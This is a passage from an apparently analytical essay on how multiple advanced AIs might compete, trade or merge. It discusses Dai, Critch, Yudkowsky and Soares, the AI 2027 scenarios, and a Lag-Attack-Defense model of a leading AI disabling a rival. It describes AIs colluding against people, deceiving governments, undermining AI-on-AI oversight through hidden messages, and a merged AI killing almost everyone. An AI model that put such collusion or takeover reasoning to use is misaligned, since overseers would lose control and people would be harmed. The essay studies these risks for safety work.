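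In the same way, an AI that is short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the work better with robots, because people don't run on chips. Salib and Goldstein make an important exception for an AI that is short of energy. People need energy too, so the AI will prefer to use it all itself and let them starve.

This exception threatens the laggard much more than it threatens people. Both AIs run on chips and electricity, so the laggard uses up resources the leader is short of. If the leader gets more out of every chip than the laggard does, the laggard's chips are worth more to it than anything the laggard could make with them. Suppose the leader has 90% of the world's chips and trade with the laggard raises its output by 2%. Seizing the other 10% of the chips would raise it by about 11%. Salib and Goldstein's model leaves out this gain because an attack ends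 the game and the winner earns nothing afterwards, whereas a real winner would keep using what it had captured.

A lagging AI may be safe if it is better than the leader at something, such as a specialised kind of research. Even then, the leader might capture a copy of it and learn the skill, whereas human conquerors can't learn from people they have killed.

The laggard's best economic protection may be to make its assets hard to seize intact. Salib and Goldstein point out that retreating armies have often burned their own crops, and suggest that people could build an emergency system to cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked. A laggard could likewise rig its data centres to destroy themselves. The leader would then gain no chips by attacking, but it would still eliminate a rival, which might be reason enough to attack if it mainly feared the laggard.

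Salib and Goldstein agree that an AI with no real limits, which could win with almost no losses or risk, would have no reason to cooperate. They think only an extremely powerful AI would be this strong relative to humanity, since it would need weapons that worked too fast for people to respond and left everything valuable intact. A leading AI might gain the same advantage over a rival AI much earlier, because a cyberattack could give it control of the rival's data centres before the rival could respond and without damaging anything valuable.

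### Would people be better off with many AIs?

Some people who expect rival AIs to coexist also hope they will, partly because of a thought experiment. Suppose each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that its goals match humanity's. If a single AI takes control of the future, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If a large population of AIs shares control, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side and can bargain or fight for it.

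If each AI independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, the probability that none is aligned is about 1 in 38,000 for a hundred AIs and 59% for five. The argument is therefore strong for a large population and fairly weak for a small group of powerful AIs.

It is also doubtful that each AI's chance of being aligned is independent of the others'. Developers use similar methods and much of the same training data, so whatever goes wrong in one AI may go wrong in all of them. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every AI is aligned and a 90% chance that none is, so people are no better off with a thousand AIs than with one. Bayesian Investor discusses a similar hope, that AIs with slightly wrong values could outvote one another's mistakes, and calls it "wildly optimistic" to expect those mistakes to be mostly uncorrelated. This is a judgement, but it seems reasonable for AIs that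 come from the same few companies.

Having several AIs may help even if the early ones share a flaw, because people can study the flaw and avoid it in later AIs, whereas with a single dominant AI they get only one attempt. But people can learn from a bad AI only if they survive it and remain free to build another, so this advantage depends on how well the existing AIs and institutions can contain bad AIs.

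Societies can contain their criminals because most people obey the law, but in the thought experiment only a tenth of the AIs are aligned. That tenth would need allies among the rest to protect people. Wu thinks they might find some, because an AI could protect people merely to keep a rival from gaining by exterminating them. This could happen, but the two rivals could also agree to divide what people own.

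People could also die in a war between AIs that were not hostile to them. Even if AIs sharing the world had only a 2% chance each year of starting a war that killed everybody, people's chance of surviving would fall below 10% after about 114 years. By then, a single AI with a 10% chance of being aligned would have been the better gamble. Many AIs would be better for people only if war was rarer than this or less deadly, or if the AIs eventually made peace permanent.

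Finally, competition could reduce the influence of AIs with good values. An aligned AI spends some of its resources on people, while an AI that doesn't care about them can spend everything on growth. Suppose that aligned AIs start with a tenth of all resources and grow by 9% a year while the others grow by 10%. After a century, the aligned share has fallen to about 4%. Aligned AIs could avoid this by investing everything first and helping people later, if people can wait that long. A tax that made every AI contribute equally would also remove the disadvantage, but the AIs that start with the other nine-tenths of resources would have to agree to it, and they don't care about helping people.

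## The case that AIs with different goals would make a deal and act as one

Law and trade can keep the peace between separate AIs, but some writers doubt that capable AIs would stay separate for long. Fighting uses up resources that both sides want, so the AIs would rather settle, and they may be able to make agreements much more binding than any treaty between states. In the extreme case they would become a single agent. The number of AIs at the start would then matter less, because a world with five would soon behave much like a world with one AI whose goal combined all of theirs.

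Suppose that a war between the leader and the laggard would destroy a fifth of all resources, and that the leader would have a 70% chance of winning. If each side values every extra unit of resources as much as the last, war is worth 56% of today's resources to the leader (70% of the remaining 80%) and 24% to the laggard. Any peaceful split that gives the leader more than 56% and the laggard more than 24% is better for both than war.

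The same arithmetic applies to states, but they still fight, sometimes because they disagree about who would win. If the leader is 90% sure of victory and the laggard puts its own chances at 40%, they will hold out for 72% and 32%, which add up to more than 100%. States that agree about the odds can still fight because neither trusts the other to keep its word. People who expect AIs to make deals think AIs could overcome both problems.

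### Trading and merging

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list, began with the choice two companies face when they want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some opportunities because each hides information from the other. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but spend more on making sure that managers and employees serve the owners.

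AIs with different goals could build a third AI whose goal is a weighted average of theirs, then give it everything they own and know. They might not have to supervise it afterwards, because its goal would be exactly the one they had agreed on. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

Dai also considered minds that can't merge in this way but can rewrite their own goals. A group of them could adopt a common goal, with a trusted outsider checking that nobody cheated. This process might stop when only two groups remained, since no outsider would be left to check.

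A decade later, Dai's *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* applied the idea to Hanson's hope that the law robots use among themselves could also protect people. Dai argues that AIs that can merge don't need law to keep the peace with one another, so there may be no such law to protect people. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, adds that copies of one AI could run much larger parts of the economy than any company does now, even if that AI has no clearly defined goal that could be merged with another's. This would leave fewer separate parties, which should make a deal among them easier to reach.

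### How two AIs could come to trust each other

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?* that AIs could read each other's minds by examining their software. Each AI would give the other its code and its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves. Each would then work out what the other wants and whether it intends to keep the agreement, and confirm that the mind it had studied was the one actually running the other's data centres.

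The final check may be the hardest, because a laggard could hand over an honest copy and keep a dishonest one running. The step before it is also hard for an unequal pair, because the leader may understand the laggard's mind perfectly well while the laggard can't understand the leader's at all. An AI that lets a rival read its mind also reveals its methods and weak points, which it will regret if the talks fail. Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs could avoid some of these problems by redesigning themselves so that others can easily see they are trustworthy. They admit that this would be a lot of trouble, but the gains from reliable promises could be enormous.

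The AIs could also build a joint successor, as Dai proposed. They would agree on its goal, design it together and check each stage of construction. Dai thought this would be much easier than verifying an existing AI, because both sides would watch the new one being built from the start. The AIs would still need to know how to give an AI a chosen goal, which human developers can't yet do reliably, and to notice if the smarter partner had hidden a bias in the design.

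The partners then have to hand over power without giving either side a chance to cheat partway through. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario about the near future, describes how this might work. Both sides gradually replace their old AIs with the new one while monitoring each other's progress. If one side breaks the agreement when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight the 30% of its own machines that now run the new AI, as well as all of its opponent's machines. Either side could hide a few data centres, but once most of its machines run the new AI, those machines will search for the hidden ones.

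This works best between equals. If each side has half the world's chips, a side that cheats has fewer chips than everyone else combined as soon as the replacement begins. But a leader with 90% of the chips would have more than everyone else combined until the replacement was about 44% complete, so it could back out of the deal for much longer.

### What a merged AI would do

Suppose that one AI wants telescopes and another wants bridges. They share 100 units of steel, and each unit is enough for one telescope or one bridge. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number for how good it is. If the two AIs' functions are U1 and U2, the merged AI maximises

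w·U1 + (1−w)·U2

where w is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the first AI's goal counts.

If U1 is the number of telescopes, U2 is the number of bridges and w is 0.6, every telescope adds 0.6 to the total and every bridge adds 0.4, so the merged AI will build 100 telescopes and no bridges. The AI that wanted bridges would have done better by fighting. Setting w at 0.5 doesn't help much, because the merged AI is then indifferent between all splits and needs another rule to choose one.

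The formula gives a more sensible answer if each AI values each additional unit less than the last. If U1 and U2 are the square roots of the two numbers, the same w of 0.6 produces 69 telescopes and 31 bridges. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, suggests that parties who want a particular split could get this kind of compromise by slightly altering their utility functions.

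Such AIs also have more to gain from a deal. If the odds of victory and the destruction were the same as before, the first AI would choose a deal over war as long as it got at least 40 telescopes, and the second would do so for at least 8 bridges.

Merging can also save steel. If a telescope mounted on a bridge takes 1.5 units instead of 2, the merged AI can build 66 telescopes and 66 bridges, which is better for both partners than an even split. It would choose this even with the simple counting goals and a w of 0.6. Two separate AIs could find the same design, but they would have to bargain over who supplied the steel.

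The AIs would also have to bargain over w. Critch points out that an agent that serves one party and ignores the other is still efficient, in the sense that no change could help one without hurting the other. So efficiency doesn't settle how to divide the gains. That depends partly on what each party could get without a deal, which each has a reason to exaggerate. Bluffing would be harder for AIs that could read each other's minds, but they could still disagree about what was fair.

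### Betting on the future

A fixed w is a mistake if the two parties have different beliefs. Critch and Russell (2017) show this with an example in *Servant of Many Masters*. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green, though neither cares about the colour.

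Suppose Alice is 90% sure that a cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. If a robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when the cake is green, each expects 90% of 30, which is 27. Both prefer this arrangement, which is a bet on the colour, but no robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can carry it out.

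Critch and Russell prove a general version of this. To be efficient, the agent must multiply each party's starting weight by the probability that party gave to everything the agent has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, a red cake changes the ratio to nine to one in Alice's favour. The economist John Harsanyi's earlier result, that the weights should stay fixed, is the special case in which both parties have the same beliefs.

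Small differences in belief can have large effects. Suppose that two AIs merge and give their goals equal weight, but one thinks a certain kind of experiment succeeds 60% of the time and the other thinks 50%. After 200 experiments, 120 of them successful, the weights have shifted to about 56 to 1 in favor of the first AI. Two AIs could therefore merge as equals and both agree in advance to terms under which the merged agent ends up serving almost only one of them.

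The loser of such a bet would want to back out, and Critch and Russell say the arrangement works only if the parties still uphold it once they know who has won. After a full merger, no separate loser remains to object.

All this assumes that the AIs know each other's beliefs and still disagree. A laggard that knows the leader usually predicts better would probably adopt the leader's beliefs, and the two would then have nothing to bet on. Critch adds that a party might accept a lower weight in exchange for the other party's information. Two superintelligences that shared all their evidence might end up with beliefs so similar that their weights hardly changed.

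### Two fictional deals

In *AI 2027*, a work of fiction meant as a serious forecast, two AIs make such a deal. *Introducing AI 2027* describes the story's timeline as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", faster than most of the team expected.

In the darker of the two endings of the scenario "AI 2027", the American company OpenBrain has an AI named Agent-5, and its Chinese competitor DeepCent has one named DeepCent-2. The two AIs have different goals, and neither has the goals its developers intended. In 2028 they secretly agree to support each other's interests against people. Each AI then persuades its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and both countries hand over more and more of their industry and armed forces to AI.

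In 2029 the two AIs propose a peace agreement under which America and China would replace them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. Its stated goal is for both countries and everyone else to flourish, but its actual goals are a compromise between those of Agent-5 and DeepCent-2. The public celebrates, and in 2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone because people are in its way.

By the middle of 2028 Agent-5 is far beyond the best human minds in every field, while DeepCent-2 was only slightly superhuman at the start of that year. It isn't obvious why Agent-5 would share the future with something so much weaker. In the story, it does so because the AIs don't want to fight, and by 2029 both countries are heavily armed. A leader that could disable its rival's weapons first might have chosen differently.

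*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), another story by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, describes a closer race. Two AIs with goals hostile to people first cooperate because neither can seize power alone. They later threaten a third AI, Elara-3, which is loyal to the United States. The three agree that Elara-3 can do as it likes with Earth and will get a quarter of outer space, which it will look after for the United States and its allies. One of the hostile AIs will get half of outer space and the other will get the remaining quarter. They too build a Consensus-1 to enforce the agreement.

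This deal is hard to carry out. The AIs need almost a year to make enough chips that can run only Consensus-1. Meanwhile, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and watch their populations closely for hidden data centres and biological weapons. The story's author admits that the treaty could just as easily have collapsed into a world war.

The author says the idea of Consensus-1 came from *AI 2027*, so the two stories' shared ending gives little support to either. The author also tried other endings but ran into problems with them, and wasn't sure whether this reflected something about the world or just a lack of imagination. The stories are useful for spelling out the steps a deal would need, but they are very weak evidence that AIs would take those steps.

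### Could AIs really merge?

Many critics doubt that AIs will have goals in a form they can merge. An AI may act as if it were maximising something without having a utility function stored anywhere, because its preferences may be spread through a neural network and mixed with everything else it has learned. Defenders answer that two AIs wouldn't need to write their goals down. They could find the parts of each network that evaluate outcomes and have a successor maximise a weighted average of the two evaluations. If some AIs' goals couldn't be separated from the rest of the network, AIs with separable goals could merge, cooperate better and outcompete them.

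The second half of this answer depends on a long period of competition among many AIs, which a leader and one laggard might not have. A better answer is that a deal doesn't have to combine goals. The AIs could divide up territory and build a successor that only enforces the boundary, as the three AIs do in the second story. The successor would need to understand the treaty, but not everything its makers want.

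Cheating may also be easier for software than for people. People have bodies, which are hard to hide from a government, but an AI could sign an agreement and keep it while a copy of itself in a distant rented data centre breaks it. A hidden copy can do little without computing power, though, and large data centres are hard to conceal. The danger is greater if a few chips are enough to run an AI that can design a weapon.

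AIs might also struggle to understand one another, because two AIs could differ far more than any two people, who share the same kind of brain and much the same emotions. Some who expect a deal reply that better reasoners agree more, since there are many ways to be wrong about a question and only one way to be right. They even expect superintelligences to predict each other well enough to cooperate without communicating. Such agreement seems more plausible about facts than about goals. And even if two AIs reasoned their way to the same answer, that wouldn't tell either of them whether the other had a hidden weapon.

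### Should people assume that AIs will collude?

The argument about deals matters in practice because some safety researchers want to use AIs to check one another, so that if one lies, another could report it. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this hope in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*. They compare it to a few children being supposed to govern a city of sociopaths. The sociopaths start out divided, and the children reward informers from a treasure chest, but this lasts only until the sociopaths realise they can take the chest. Yudkowsky and Soares add that AIs can already send each other hidden messages.

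Defenders of the plan object that people have assumed AIs would collude without properly arguing for it. As with a plot to rob Hanson's retirees, more plotters mean more possible informers, and one may be enough to ruin the plot. If each AI independently has a 90% chance of staying loyal, a plot between two AIs will hold 81% of the time, but a plot among twenty will hold only about 12% of the time. Collusion is also harder for AIs with different training and opposing jobs, especially if they have few ways to communicate and no memory of earlier tasks.

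The other side replies that if twenty minds far smarter than ours would all gain by cooperating, we shouldn't expect to think of every way they might do it. They also don't need similar goals. They would have nothing to agree on only if their goals were exactly opposite, such as building as many telescopes as possible and building as few as possible. Two AIs that merely want different things would both rather toss a coin to decide who gets the universe than let people switch them off.

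The sceptics are right that this doesn't prove that every group of AIs will collude, since a single arrangement that prevented collusion would refute that claim. They also point out that a system can be very good at answering questions without having any long-term aims that would give it a reason to collude. But their safeguards depend on people choosing the AIs, assigning their jobs and controlling the channels between them. If a leader and a laggard ran their own data centres, there would be only two of them and they could talk for as long as they liked. The sceptics themselves say that these conditions favour collusion.

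### Why AIs might leave people out

A deal between AIs could bring lasting peace and still be a disaster for everyone else. European powers fought each other for centuries, yet they divided most of Africa among themselves largely by negotiation. They included one another because each could do the others serious harm. A local ruler who tried to play two of them off against each other was at a disadvantage, because the two had much more contact with each other and understood each other much better.

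Yudkowsky and Soares give starker examples. They note that people never respected the dodo's property rights. They also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. The mice decide by running across a board, and the human residents must obey. Nobody could predict when the humans would revolt, but it is safe to predict that the mice wouldn't be in charge for long.

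Unlike the mice, people are building the AIs and, for now, can turn them off. The comparison fits the beginning less well than it fits a late stage, when the AIs have their own factories and power stations. Until then, people have something to bargain with, but a promise made early on must still hold once people can no longer punish anyone for breaking it.

A joint successor could in principle solve this, as it does for the AIs, but Yudkowsky and Soares think people couldn't use the method. If an AI offered to let us help oversee building a successor, we couldn't supply a trustworthy design ourselves or tell an honest proposal from one that would cheat us. The world leaders in both stories make this mistake.

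So people would probably need an AI on their side that could check the design for them. In the second story, people keep Earth and a quarter of space only because Elara-3 takes part in the talks. One loyal AI among several might be enough, if it was strong enough that the others preferred a deal to a fight and people knew which one was loyal.

Even a merged goal that included people might give them very little. In the example with telescopes and bridges, a party with a weight of 1% would get no steel if each AI's utility were the number of its products, and about a hundredth of a unit if it were the square root of that number. People would be safer with a guaranteed share of resources than with a small weight in the merged goal.

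Dai also sees a problem for corrigible AIs, which let people switch them off or change them. Many safety researchers want AIs to be corrigible, but a corrigible AI can't easily merge with one that isn't, because their successor can't both obey people and refuse to. The AI that people control best might then find it hardest to join with others, and it would have to compete against AIs that had joined forces. It could still agree to a treaty that set aside a fixed share for people, but a successor strong enough to enforce that treaty would also have to stop people from changing it later.

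## How large a head start exclusion takes

A leader that could disable its rival before the rival could protect itself would have little need for a deal. Whether it could do so depends on the size of its lead and on how long each side needs to prepare. A three-month lead is plenty if an attack takes a week to prepare, but not if the attack takes two years and the rival needs only a month to build a lasting defence.

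In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein turn this idea into a simple model they call Lag-Attack-Defense. They circulated the paper as a draft in 2023, and no journal seems to have published it since.

### The race between attack and defence

The model has four quantities, all measured in time:

- Takeoff time runs from the moment an AI comes into existence until it is pursuing its own goals freely and is able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
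- Lag time runs from the start of the leader's takeoff to the start of the laggard's.
- Attack time is how long the leader then needs to plan and carry out an attack that would permanently disable an undefended rival.
- Defence time is how long the laggard needs, after its own takeoff, to plan and complete a defence.

Start counting when the leader's takeoff begins. The leader's attack arrives after its takeoff time plus its attack time. The laggard's defence is ready after the lag, plus its takeoff time, plus its defence time. The leader wins if the attack arrives first:

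takeoff + attack < lag + takeoff + defence

Takeoff time is on both sides, so it cancels:

attack < lag + defence

Suppose that takeoff takes 12 months, the rival is 3 months behind, the leader's attack takes 4 months and the rival's defence takes 2. The leader attacks in month 16, and the defence would have been ready in month 17. If takeoff takes only one month, the leader attacks in month 5 and the defence would have been ready in month 6, so the leader still wins by a month.

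Rearranging the inequality shows that exclusion requires a lag longer than the attack time minus the defence time. If defending takes longer than attacking, this difference is negative, so the leader wins however small its lead. If the lag is longer than the attack time, the leader strikes before the laggard finishes its takeoff, so the laggard loses no matter how quickly it could have defended itself.

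Either condition is enough for the leader to win, but the leader can also win without them. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, the attack takes 100 units of time, the defence 50 and the lag 51. The lag and the defence together take 101 units, so the leader wins by one unit. They then suppose that people limit the AIs' resources, which makes attack and defence both take 50% longer. The attack now takes 150 units, while the lag and the defence together take 126, so the laggard survives.

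If both AIs could instead attack and defend twice as fast as in the original example, the attack would take 50 units and the lag of 51 would be enough by itself. A few months' lead rarely decides a war between human armies because they take years to build new weapons, but it could easily decide one between AIs that do everything faster.

### From durations to probabilities

Nobody knows how long any of these things would take. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest a rough way to proceed anyway, which is to ask how likely each ordering of lag, attack and defence is. Their example is someone who expects the lag to last months, and expects attacks and defences to take days, with a defence taking about half as long as an attack:

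| Longest to shortest | Probability | Does the leader win? |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 70% | Yes |
| Lag, defence, attack | 20% | Yes |
| Defence, attack, lag | 1% | Yes |
| Defence, lag, attack | 1% | Yes |
| Attack, lag, defence | 4% | Perhaps |
| Attack, defence, lag | 4% | Perhaps |

The leader wins in the first four rows, so its chance of winning is at least 92%. It could be higher, because the leader also wins in the last two rows if the lag and the defence together take longer than the attack.

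The 92% illustrates the method and isn't a forecast. Anyone who expects a lead of months and an attack that takes days has already assumed that the leader will win. A break-in might take days, but permanently disabling an AI with backups in several countries could take much longer, and the lead might not last months.

A more precise method gives each duration an average and a spread. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that all three follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). With small spreads and averages of 15 for the lag, 30 for the attack time and 3 for the defence time, they find that the leader has about a 0.3% chance of winning. With averages of 60, 6 and 3, the leader almost certainly wins.

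A less lopsided example shows the effect of a head start more clearly. Its numbers are invented and don't come from the draft. Suppose an attack takes 6 months on average, with a standard deviation of 2 months. A defence takes 2 months on average and the lag averages 3 months, each with a standard deviation of 1 month. The leader's average margin is 2 + 3 − 6, or minus one month. If the three durations are independent and normally distributed, the standard deviation of the margin is the square root of 4 + 1 + 1, about 2.4 months. The leader wins when the margin is positive, which happens about 34% of the time. Cutting the average attack time to 4 months raises this to about 66%.

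With the six-month attack, the leader would need an average lead of 4 months for an even chance of winning, and about 7 months for a 90% chance. The extra 3 months make up for not knowing how long the leader's attack and the laggard's defence will take. A leader that could predict both exactly would need only slightly more than 4 months.

### When an attack is worth the risk

So far the leader attacks automatically. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let it choose, by comparing how much it values victory, a failed attack and no attack. If p is its chance of success and u stands for the value of an outcome, it attacks when

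p × u(victory) + (1 − p) × u(failed attack) > u(no attack)

which, as long as victory is better than failure, is the same as

p > (u(no attack) − u(failed attack)) / (u(victory) − u(failed attack))

Suppose the leader assigns a value of 100 to victory, 60 to leaving the laggard alone and 20 to a failed attack. The threshold is (60 − 20) / (100 − 20), or 50%. This leader would not attack with the 34% chance calculated above, but it would with the 66% chance. If it also feared that the laggard would overtake it, it might value leaving the laggard alone at only 40. The threshold would then fall to 25%, and the leader would attack even with a 34% chance.

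If a failed attack is no worse than no attack, the threshold is zero, so the leader attacks whenever it has any chance of success. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think a failed attack would probably be somewhat worse, because it uses up resources and the laggard might retaliate or refuse to trade. They conclude that the leader will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty. This is a large exception, since a laggard backed by an army or a nuclear-armed state can impose a very substantial one.

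They also expect the laggard to almost always defend itself. An AI that loses halfway through building a defence is no worse off than one that never started, so even a small chance of finishing in time makes the effort worthwhile. But this assumes that defence takes few resources, and a laggard that uses half its computing power for security has less left for catching up.

The laggard could attack instead, but it starts later. If the leader defends itself, the laggard wins only if its attack time plus the lag is shorter than the leader's defence time. With a six-month attack, a three-month lag and a two-month defence, each with the same spread as before, that happens about 0.2% of the time. The leader might also strike while the laggard was preparing. A laggard would therefore attack only if it was fairly sure that the leader was neither defending itself nor attacking.

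### Not knowing who is ahead

An AI may not know whether it is the leader, since the most advanced systems may be secret. The four-month attack succeeds 66% of the time for an AI that is three months ahead and about 2% of the time for one that is three months behind. An AI that thinks it is equally likely to be three months ahead or behind therefore has about a 34% chance of success. If it requires a 50% chance to attack, it will hold back, though it would have attacked if it had been sure it was ahead.

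The real chance is even lower, because an AI that is behind may be disabled before it can strike. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect uncertainty about who is ahead to push AIs towards defence, and they suggest making it harder for AIs to learn about one another's position and capabilities.

This could backfire if uncertain parties tend to overrate themselves. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that states might fight because they believe they have a good chance of winning. According to the paper, the danger of miscalculation is greatest in a crisis, when leaders have to make quick decisions while flooded with AI-generated data. Superintelligences might judge their chances better than governments do, but one that knows little about its rival can still be badly wrong.

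Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein advise hiding information, but they acknowledge that political scientists often recommend the opposite, because rivals who know each other's strength can more easily agree on terms. Hiding information makes sense in their model, where the AIs can't bargain. If real AIs can, it might block a deal that would have prevented the attack.

### More than one rival

To exclude everyone, the leader has to beat every rival. If it has a 90% chance of beating each one, independent of the others, its chance of beating them all is 59% with five rivals and 35% with ten. A leader that attacks only when its chance of success is at least 50% would attack five rivals but not ten.

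But the chances might not be independent. If all ten rivals run on similar software, one flaw could expose them all, and the leader could have nearly a 90% chance of beating all ten. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend many different kinds of AI for this reason, though they admit that the variety could make it harder to align them all by the same method.

The leader's chance of success against each rival also falls as the number of rivals grows, because it has to divide its effort among them and they may help defend one another.

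However, the leader may not need to beat all ten at once. The rivals furthest behind are the least dangerous and the slowest to defend themselves, so it could start with the two closest to it. With a 90% chance of disabling each, it would have an 81% chance of disabling both. It could use the time this gained to deal with the others, though they would be on their guard by then.

### What the model leaves out

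In the model, a laggard that completes its defence is safe for ever, but real defences become outdated. A leader that kept improving might later find a way through, so the laggard would have to keep improving its defence for as long as both existed.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention an alternative from the economics of conflict. If the leader commits computing power C1 to the conflict and the laggard commits C2, the leader's chance of winning could be

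C1^m / (C1^m + C2^m)

where m sets how much an advantage in computing power counts. If the leader commits nine times as much as the laggard, it wins 90% of the time when m is 1, 75% when m is one half and about 99% when m is 2. On this view, resources matter as well as time, and there is no date after which the laggard is safe.

The speed of takeoff also matters. Bostrom imagines two projects that each need a year to get from human level to superintelligence, one starting six months before the other. If most of the progress comes in the last three months, the leader is superintelligent three months before the laggard's rapid progress begins, so a six-month head start gives it an enormous lead in capability. The simple model leaves this out because its outcome depends only on whether the attack or the defence is ready first. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the shape of takeoff could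 matter if the outcome depended on relative capability.

The model also has only one round. In reality, the leader could take a smaller step before its main attack. Suppose it sabotaged the laggard's training run and set the laggard back three months. In the example with the six-month attack, the lag would grow from 3 months to 6, and the leader's chance of winning would rise from 34% to about 79%. This makes exclusion look easier than in a single round. But the sabotage would warn the laggard, and if it required the leader to reveal its best methods, the main attack might be less likely to work.

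Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also assume that the AIs can't bargain, on the grounds that a leader could take whatever the laggard conceded and attack anyway.

Finally, defence time covers only what the laggard does after its own takeoff, but its developers could start much earlier. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that developers use AI to find and fix the flaws in their own systems in advance. If the laggard's developers could finish a lasting defence before the leader could attack, no head start would be long enough. So the head start needed depends heavily on whether good defences are possible, and on how long they take compared with attacks.

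### Whether attack or defence is easier

Scholars of war use the term "offence-defence balance" for the relative ease of attacking and defending. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask what happens to this balance when both sides invest more.

Garfinkel and Dafoe start with a wall along a border. A wall that covers half the border is of little use, because the attacker can go around it. Doubling its length to cover the whole border makes it much more than twice as effective. France's Maginot Line didn't cover the Belgian frontier, partly because of the expense, and the German plan in 1940 took advantage of the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that if both sides had spent twice as much, the defence would probably have done notably better.

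Software has gaps too. Suppose a system has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds and fixes D. An attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. If neither side finds more than N, the average number is

A × (N − D) / N

With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, this gives:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
|---|---|
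| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

Better tools for finding flaws help the attacker at first and the defender later, even if the attacker is better at finding them. If the laggard's systems have 100 flaws, the leader can use only those it finds and the laggard doesn't. When the leader finds 30 and the laggard finds 10, the leader can use 27 on average. If both become three times as good, the leader finds 90, the laggard finds 30, and the leader can use 63. Once the laggard finds all 100, the leader can use none of them.

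The laggard has to survive until then, and it may never get there. The formula assumes that nobody adds new flaws, but developers constantly write new code. It also assumes that the two sides differ only in how many flaws they find. A far more capable leader might find kinds of flaw that the laggard couldn't recognise, however much it searched with its weaker tools.

Garfinkel and Dafoe note that automated tools may tend to find the same flaws, which favours the defender because an attacker gains nothing from a flaw the defender has already fixed. This effect is more likely to protect an AI that is nearly level with its attacker than one that is far behind.

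The balance between offense and defense affects how much actors want to attack as well as their chance of success. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that when attacking is easy, everyone feels more threatened and more inclined to strike first. They add that other scholars dispute this, with one argument being that wars are less predictable when attacking is easy, which could deter leaders who dislike risk.

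### What AI is doing to software security

In 2026, AI made finding software flaws much easier. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of publicly disclosed flaws passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than twice the total for all of 2025. In July, Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in one monthly update. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to fix flaws found by one AI model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In November, outages at several large organisations suggested that hurried fixes were breaking things.

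Flaws found by AI may also be more serious. Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, a news report on the company's own analysis, writes that they are more likely to let outsiders run their own programs on the affected machine. Attackers may need less time as well. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, reports a programmer's experience that an AI agent can find a flaw from little more than a rumour that it exists.

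In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, attack times are falling and defence times seem to be falling more slowly, which favours the leader. But defenders can start fixing a flaw once it is disclosed, so the record count also fits the early part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern, in which both sides find more flaws and the attacker gains for a while. We can't tell from the count alone how many flaws are left.

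Most of the delay in 2026 came from people and organisations. A bank has to test a fix, schedule it and risk bringing down the payment system. An AI that ran its own data centres could make the same change in minutes without hiring contractors, so these reports probably overstate how long a lagging superintelligence would need to fix its systems.

The companies a laggard relied on might be much slower to fix their software. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang note in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that critical infrastructure can go without fixes for years or even decades. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that defenders benefit from high investment only if they actually invest. A laggard with perfect software could still lose its electricity because a power company had neglected its own software.

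Defenders can also put several obstacles in an attacker's way. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models layered defences and finds that the risk of a breach depends heavily on how fast attackers get past each layer compared with how fast defenders detect them. An attacker that gets past each of five independent layers 10% of the time gets past all five once in 100,000 attempts. A faster attacker that gets past each layer 20% of the time succeeds about once in 3,000 attempts, and the defender needs two or three more layers to make up for it. The paper adds that defenders can slow down risky actions, for example by requiring human approval. That works poorly if the leader can deceive the person who approves them.

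A more lasting answer would be software without the flaws. In formal verification, a programmer writes a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires, and a small, trusted program checks the proof. This used to take so much expert labour that few people did it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to make it common, because AI can write the proofs and its mistakes don't matter if the checker rejects every invalid one. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that proofs could replace the race to fix flaws one by one, though Galois works in formal verification and has an interest in saying so.

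*Can we secure AI with formal methods* reports 2025 results for AI models asked to write programs together with proofs. The models succeeded on 27% of tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny, three systems for checking such proofs. On a related Dafny test that involved only verification, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. At that pace, current models probably do far better than the 2025 figures.

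If verification becomes easy enough, defence times could fall a lot, and a laggard could do most of its defensive work before anyone could attack it. But a proof covers only the properties in its specification. It can show that a program never reads memory it shouldn't, but not that the operator is honest, that the chips work as described or that nobody will bomb the building.

### Defending everything at once

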